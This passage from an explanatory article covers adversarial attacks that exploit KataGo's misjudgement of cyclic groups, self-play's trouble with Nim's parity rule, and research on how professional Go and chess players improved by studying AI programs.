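The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the recapture as forbidden. The rule rarely affects the result of a game, so self-play may have given the network few examples from which to learn when it matters.

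The transformer's losses show that a convolutional design isn't necessary for the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. However, this doesn't rule out Wu's idea about counting, because a transformer could also learn to pass counts from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a network that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

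### The networks of 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops, eyes and neighbouring groups combine in too many ways to cover with examples. People can often understand the idea from a few examples.

KataGo has become considerably stronger since the published attacks. A large network added in April 2026 is the strongest one with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), still described support for training transformers as experimental. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

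That is encouraging, but AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its announcement doesn't mention cyclic groups. Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on the networks of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how vulnerable they are. We can't tell from KataGo's ratings either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, and a weakness shared by all the networks would hardly affect the results.

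### A children's game that self-play does not master

Cyclic groups are rare in normal games of Go, so KataGo understandably learned little about them. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. AlphaZero-style programs have trouble with the rule that determines which player can force a win from any position.

To find the best move, write each pile's size in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against best play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the count is:

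| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two objects from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. Any move by the opponent then makes at least one column odd, and the player can make them all even again.

The rule depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Parity is hard for a network to learn gradually because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows every digit in a column except one still can't tell whether the total is odd or even. In Go, by contrast, a network that recognises a few useful shapes already plays better than one that recognises none.

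Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that self-play makes this worse. Weak players often lose from winning positions, so many of the results the value head learns from are misleading. They cite experiments in which a modest share of wrong labels made a network's predictions of parity no better than chance. They therefore expected AlphaZero-style programs to struggle with Nim on large enough boards.

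Søren Riis, one of the researchers behind this work, said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* (March 2026) that such a program can become competitive and still miss the best move in many positions. Anyone who learned Nim from its games might pick up habits that often win, but wouldn't learn the rule for winning.

A network's input also matters. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* reports that a network shown only the current position stays close to guessing, while one that also sees the previous position can learn a simpler rule. Suppose a player leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, so all three columns have changed. The player can change all three back by reducing the 4 (100) to 3 (011), which leaves 1, 3 and 2. The player only has to look at what changed, without adding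 up the columns. But this rule is less general than the full one, because it only works if the player's last move left an even number of 1s in every column.

### Different answers to nearly the same question

Researchers can also find a program's mistakes without beating it, by checking whether its answers are consistent. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Lan and colleagues that added two moves to Go positions. With 800 search visits, KataGo rated the positions about the same as before, but with fewer than 50, the extra moves could make it play badly.

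Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so the altered input implies that KataGo had just played a poor move. This objection matters for judging whether an opponent could exploit the mistake in a real game, but less for judging what the network has learned, since a good evaluation of the board shouldn't depend much on how the stones got there.

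A 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in chess engines. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. If an engine evaluates the two versions differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, so a researcher can detect an error without knowing the correct evaluation. Large differences are more informative because small ones may only be noise.

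KataGo can also fail in a position where the winning method is easy to state. Wang and colleagues built one in which Black has several separate groups. If White plays between two of them, Black should connect those two at once. Otherwise Black can connect any two. Black eventually joins all the groups and captures a large White group, though a single missed reply can lose the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

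### A missing concept or one with limits?

One explanation for KataGo's losses is that it lacks a concept beginners have. A beginner understands that capture applies to groups of any shape, including loops. KataGo still fails on some loops after training on many others, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs don't represent cyclic shapes as a feature. KataGo therefore doesn't understand capture, if understanding it means applying the rule to any group.

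KataGo evaluates the safety of ordinary groups better than people do, and it could hardly win without that ability. Changing one stone to break a loop can greatly change its evaluation, and a few channels respond strongly to the same change. The network therefore represents something about loops, though not in a form that leads to good evaluations. People can also misjudge a two-headed dragon the first time they see one. On this view, KataGo has a useful concept of a safe group that fails outside the kinds of positions it trained on.

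The second view fits the evidence from Go better because KataGo judges ordinary positions so reliably. Nim is closer to the first view, since a program can play it reasonably well without having learned the rule.

Studying a network's activations won't help anyone learn a concept the network lacks. A probe might find a direction for "safe group" in KataGo that predicts the results of normal games very well, but a player who trusted it over a simple count of liberties would lose to the cyclic attack. A player can still learn something valuable from a concept that works only in some positions, but also has to learn where it fails.

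The search for new concepts in AlphaZero wasn't designed to find those limits. If AlphaZero had learned a mistaken concept about positions that self-play rarely reaches, prototypes from its own games would probably not expose the mistake, and the student network could learn it too. Checking the moves with a strong engine would help, but the cyclic attack shows that several programs can share an error and that a lot of search may not correct it.

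A tougher test would be to train an adversary from positions where the new concept implies a plan. If the adversary could not refute the plan, players would have better reason to trust it. People could see that KataGo was wrong about cyclic groups because they already knew the rule for capturing stones, but they would have no such rule for checking a new strategic idea.

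## What have human players absorbed by studying the machines' play directly?

Professional Go players copied the programs' moves, tried them in tournaments and, from late 2017, ran programs at home to check their own games, without waiting for researchers to interpret a network. If players can learn new strategy this way, research on a network's internals has to give them something they can't get from the moves.

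### Move 37 and the corner invasion

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in a match in Seoul. Its move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, which lets the opponent take territory along the fourth. Most players thought that was too much to give away.

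David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, recalls the reaction in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Go players learn early to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some of those watching thought the operator had made a mistake. Silver says that players now accept the idea as part of Go knowledge. But a player can learn little about other positions from one good move, and a single game isn't enough to work out when a strong position in the centre is worth giving up territory for.

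Patterns in the corners are easier to learn because they come up in every game. Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. In a 3-3 invasion, Black plays on the third line from both edges, between that stone and the corner. Black usually secures a small territory there, while White gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Players long considered early corner invasions a bad trade, as Fanatical Futurist (2026) notes. The wall seemed very useful while the board was almost empty. The programs invaded early anyway, and professionals followed, adopting a new evaluation in which the corner is worth more and the wall less than they had thought.

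Silver also says that AlphaGo Zero, during 40 days of training, found the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals studied the new patterns from the moves alone, without seeing the network's activations, and now play them in top-level games.

### Measuring the quality of 5.8 million moves

These examples don't show whether players improved overall. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and scored each one as

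quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's choice would give the player a 54% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51%, the score is 97.

The average quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. In the graph of this rise, the bands around the line show uncertainty about the average, not the range of players. Some readers have misread them, including Karlsson, who wrote in an essay that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest had been before AI, then added a correction.

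Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. They call this the novel move, and after 2016 it tended to come earlier. Their regression gives the following average quality scores, in percentage points relative to other moves before superhuman AI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
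| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be worse than players' other moves, but after superhuman AI appeared they were almost as good. The paper suggests that AI improved play partly by encouraging players to leave familiar paths. The figures support this only modestly. Each game has at most one novel move among the 60, so the extra gain of about half a point on those moves adds less than 0.01 to the average gain of about 0.6. A novel move might lead to better moves later in the game, but the regression doesn't measure that.

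### Memorised answers or better judgement?

A player who had only memorised KataGo's moves would also score higher. Shin and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways, including by excluding the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40% of the total. The quality of the rest still rose after 2016.

This is useful evidence, but a memorised move can pass the filter. Players studied with several programs, and a move memorised from another program may be KataGo's second choice. It would count as different from KataGo's move and still get a high score.

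The researchers' evidence from later in the game is harder to explain by memory. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the database, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply. Yet the quality of play rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the opening moves. It also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

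The researchers used a similar test to check whether the "new" human moves were ones that players had seen on their computers. They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer get credit for novelty. The rise in novelty hardly changed. However, at 60 moves a game, the added moves make up about 10,000 games, a small sample of what players could generate at home.

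Together, the tests make pure memorisation unlikely. Professionals seem to have learned something they can apply in positions they have not seen before, at least in the stage after the opening.

### The gains came with the analysis tools

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that professional play hardly changed until Leela Zero came out in October 2017, which suggests that watching AlphaGo in March 2016 was not enough to improve it. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, using Leela Zero to evaluate them. Over whole games, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice.

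After October 2017, the losses shrank clearly in the first 50 moves but showed no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also reports improvement concentrated in the early game, based on 749,190 moves, along with closer agreement between the players' moves and the program's suggestions.

DeepMind had released only AlphaGo's moves, including those from 50 games it played against itself. With Leela Zero and an analysis program such as Lizzie, a player could load any position and see several candidate moves, each with its win rate and predicted continuation. The player could also try a different move and see how much it lowered the win rate.

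The 2020 study tested whether access to these tools made the difference by comparing professionals in military service with other professionals. South Korean men serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in service had little time or computing power for Go programs. Their play did not improve. After the open-source programs appeared, the other professionals lost 0.28 percentage points less per move than those in service. When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

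Military service could harm a player's game for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the comparison with professionals who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, and found no clear effect. This check makes the study much stronger than a simple comparison of the years before and after 2016. But a player in the army also misses conversations with colleagues who use the programs, so some of the benefit may have reached players through other people.

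Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players need to see an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. But "reasoning" overstates what Lizzie displays. Its win rates come from the value head and MCTS, and its continuations come from the search tree, so neither shows what the network computes inside a forward pass. The tools also gave players far more material than AlphaGo's published games did, and let them ask about their own mistakes. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, even if players did not understand how the program reasons.

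Cheating does happen, but it can't explain the improvement either. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online tournament game and lost an average of 1.0 points per move over the first 50 moves, compared with 2.4 in the player's other games. But the improvement among Korean professionals was already clear in data that end in March 2020, before the pandemic had moved many matches online.

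### Can a program grade its own students?

Each of these studies uses a Go program to measure how good moves are. Players who train with KataGo will tend to choose the kinds of moves KataGo rates highly, including any that it overrates. Removing the exact matches doesn't solve this, because KataGo still grades the remaining moves.

The results don't depend on one network, since the improvement appears whether Leela Zero or KataGo grades the moves. The two networks learned in similar ways, though, and Go programs can share a mistake, as their losses to weak opponents show. Shin, Kim and Kim also checked that their measure is related to winning in games between humans. Over the first 150 moves, winners lost an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers lost 3.88, although this gap is small compared with the variation from move to move.

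Results between humans can't measure the improvement directly, because if every professional gets better at the same rate, their records against each other stay the same. A cleaner test would have professionals from before and after 2016 play each other, which is no longer possible. Games against a program of fixed strength come closest, but no series of such games from before 2016 exists against an opponent as strong as KataGo.

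### More unsettled positions

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a change in an aspect of style they call strategic tension. A position has high tension if the fates of several groups of stones are linked, so that a move in one place affects many others.

They treat the board as a network. Its nodes are the groups of stones and the empty areas that neither side clearly controls. To see which nodes depend on each other, the researchers ask KataGo who is likely to own each point at the end of the game, add a stone on a random empty point, and ask again. If the expected ownership around groups i and j shifts by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the link between them has the weight

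w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δᵢ·Δⱼ| · √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

The average is over several random stones. The first factor weakens the link as the distance d grows, and L sets how quickly. The E terms depend on how many liberties a group has or how large an area is, and 19 is the width of the board.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which rises when many nodes are strongly linked at once. For example, if there are four groups and every link has a weight of 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1 when the groups form two separate pairs and 3 when each group is linked to all the others. In the second case, a player can't settle one group without affecting the rest.

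The researchers applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 from each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Professionals after 2016 came close to Leela Zero's slightly higher total.

The start date casts some doubt on the claim in the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the early rise coincides with the first successful MCTS programs, such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were still far weaker than professionals, who would have had little reason to imitate them. Online play and game databases are at least as plausible a cause. AlphaGo may have sped up a change already under way, which fits the peak in 2016–2019. However, the study has no control group like the players in military service.

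General improvement doesn't explain the rise in tension, since tension falls among amateurs as their skill increases. Beginners' games are tense because they crowd their stones together and leave many of them in danger. Random moves also produce high tension. Modern professionals differ from both, capturing fewer stones than beginners and playing closer to the previous move than a random player would.

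Human players seem to have learned to leave more of the board unsettled, but they still play the resulting complicated positions less well than the programs do. In evenly balanced games, the professionals' error rate rises through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the rate in games between programs stays low.

### New patterns, but fewer of them

Corner patterns are the clearest evidence that players adopted ideas they hadn't used before. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner across 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular pattern of the AI era rose from a share of about 0% before February 2017 to 18.7% soon after, while the old favourites quickly fell out of use.

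Variety shrank at the same time. The four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of play for about 15 years, but their share then rose to as much as 37%. The researchers also summed the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the equivalent number of equally popular patterns, which fell from about 200 to 20.

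The best players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. The 2025 study suggests that strong players learn more from a program that doesn't explain its moves, because they can work out the reasons themselves. This is plausible, but the figures don't test it, because a player who understands a pattern and one who has only memorised it would play the same eight moves. The best players may also have had more time to prepare, and the study has no comparison group to separate these possibilities.

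Beheim (2025) seems to disagree. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* examines 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and concludes that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in openings. The difference comes mainly from what each study counts. Beheim looks at the first two moves, when each player usually takes a corner with one of a few familiar moves. The programs rated those moves as good, but changed how players continue after them.

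The rise in novelty is compatible with the fall in variety if players use fewer patterns within each corner but combine them in new ways across the board. The Go teacher Nate Morse describes such a change in Lantz's *go lives*, an interview from August 2026. He says the programs taught players that they can break off any standard pattern when the rest of the board makes another move more urgent. Choi and colleagues excluded sequences in which the players did not alternate within the corner, so their count misses many of these interruptions and may overstate how uniform openings have become.

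Agreement with a program is also poor evidence of copying unless we know how often players' moves matched the program's before they could study it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. In the 2023 study, about 40% of all professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, but a 37% match rate doesn't prove that a player has stopped thinking.

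### A memorised pattern used as strategy

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. In the second game, Shin played the "flying knife", a long corner pattern that players have studied extensively with AI. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin chose the pattern to fill a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

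Morse adds that KataGo treats the flying knife as a difficult fight in which an opponent is likely to go wrong. Shin had memorised the answers, many of them from KataGo, but the decision to use them to protect a lead did not come from memory. Studies that treat memorisation and understanding as alternatives can miss this combination.

The match is weak evidence of how much people have learned overall. Shin had a large head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo also played without its settings for handicap games. But Shin's success shows that a player can use knowledge taken from a program in a serious game against it.

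Morse thought Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo in this match, and that the program's main advantage was in judging which of two good-looking positions was better. This is one teacher's opinion, but it suggests that people have found the program's evaluation of positions hardest to absorb. Morse also said that top players no longer apply most of what they learn from playing AI to their games against other people.

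### AlphaZero's style in chess

Chess has no date as clear as October 2017, because professionals had trained with programs stronger than themselves for years before AlphaZero appeared. This makes later changes in their play harder to trace to AlphaZero.

The best-known study of AlphaZero's style is *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the titled player Natasha Regan. They picked out habits in AlphaZero's games that a reader could try to adopt. AlphaZero often pushes a rook's pawn far up the board to cramp the enemy king. It also gives up pawns or pieces to keep the opponent's pieces out of play, and it can sustain the pressure for dozens of moves.

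As with the concepts shown to the grandmasters, strong players already knew these devices but would often have thought they required giving up too much. The book has an advantage over a list of concept vectors because Sadler and Regan could explain an idea in words and illustrate it with complete games. But they picked the themes by reading the games, and a theme that seems to explain a move may have little to do with why the network chose it.

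In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka look at older chess computers as practice partners that could stand in for missing human opponents. Players can improve that way just by playing more, so better results after training with a computer wouldn't show that they had learned strategy new to chess.

### What a player can get without opening the network

Players can use an analysis tool to test their own theories. Morse describes starting with a theory, for example that a certain exchange of moves should raise the score by half a point, and trying it on KataGo. If the score drops by three points instead, Morse looks for the reason the theory was wrong. A player can repeat this with hundreds of positions from their own games. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had a few dozen positions at most and could not ask about alternatives.

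An ordinary engine also gives players much of what interpretability research has recovered. It immediately shows the line behind Leela's knight sacrifice on g6, and a normal search finds nearly all the solutions that Leela's final layer drops. A Go player can test whether a distant stone matters to a corner invasion by taking it off the board and seeing whether the evaluation changes.

The tool evaluates each position separately and doesn't group positions by idea, so the player has to notice when two moves in different games are good for the same reason. Players are likely to notice the reasons they already have names for. Schut and colleagues tried to group positions by idea with their prototypes, but no analysis tool offers players anything similar.

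Researchers can also test an explanation of a network's evaluation by suppressing only the internal feature that is supposed to matter, while leaving the position unchanged. Removing a stone is a less precise test because it changes the position itself, so the evaluation may shift for several reasons at once. So far, researchers have used suppression mostly to study tactics and simple facts about the board, and not judgements like the value of a corner against a wall, which professionals learned from the networks' moves.

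Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on equal terms. One group of strong players could study positions grouped by a network's concepts, while another spent the same time using an analysis tool on equally difficult positions in random order. Both would then solve new positions without help. If the first group did better, they would have learned something from the grouping that the moves and evaluations alone did not teach.
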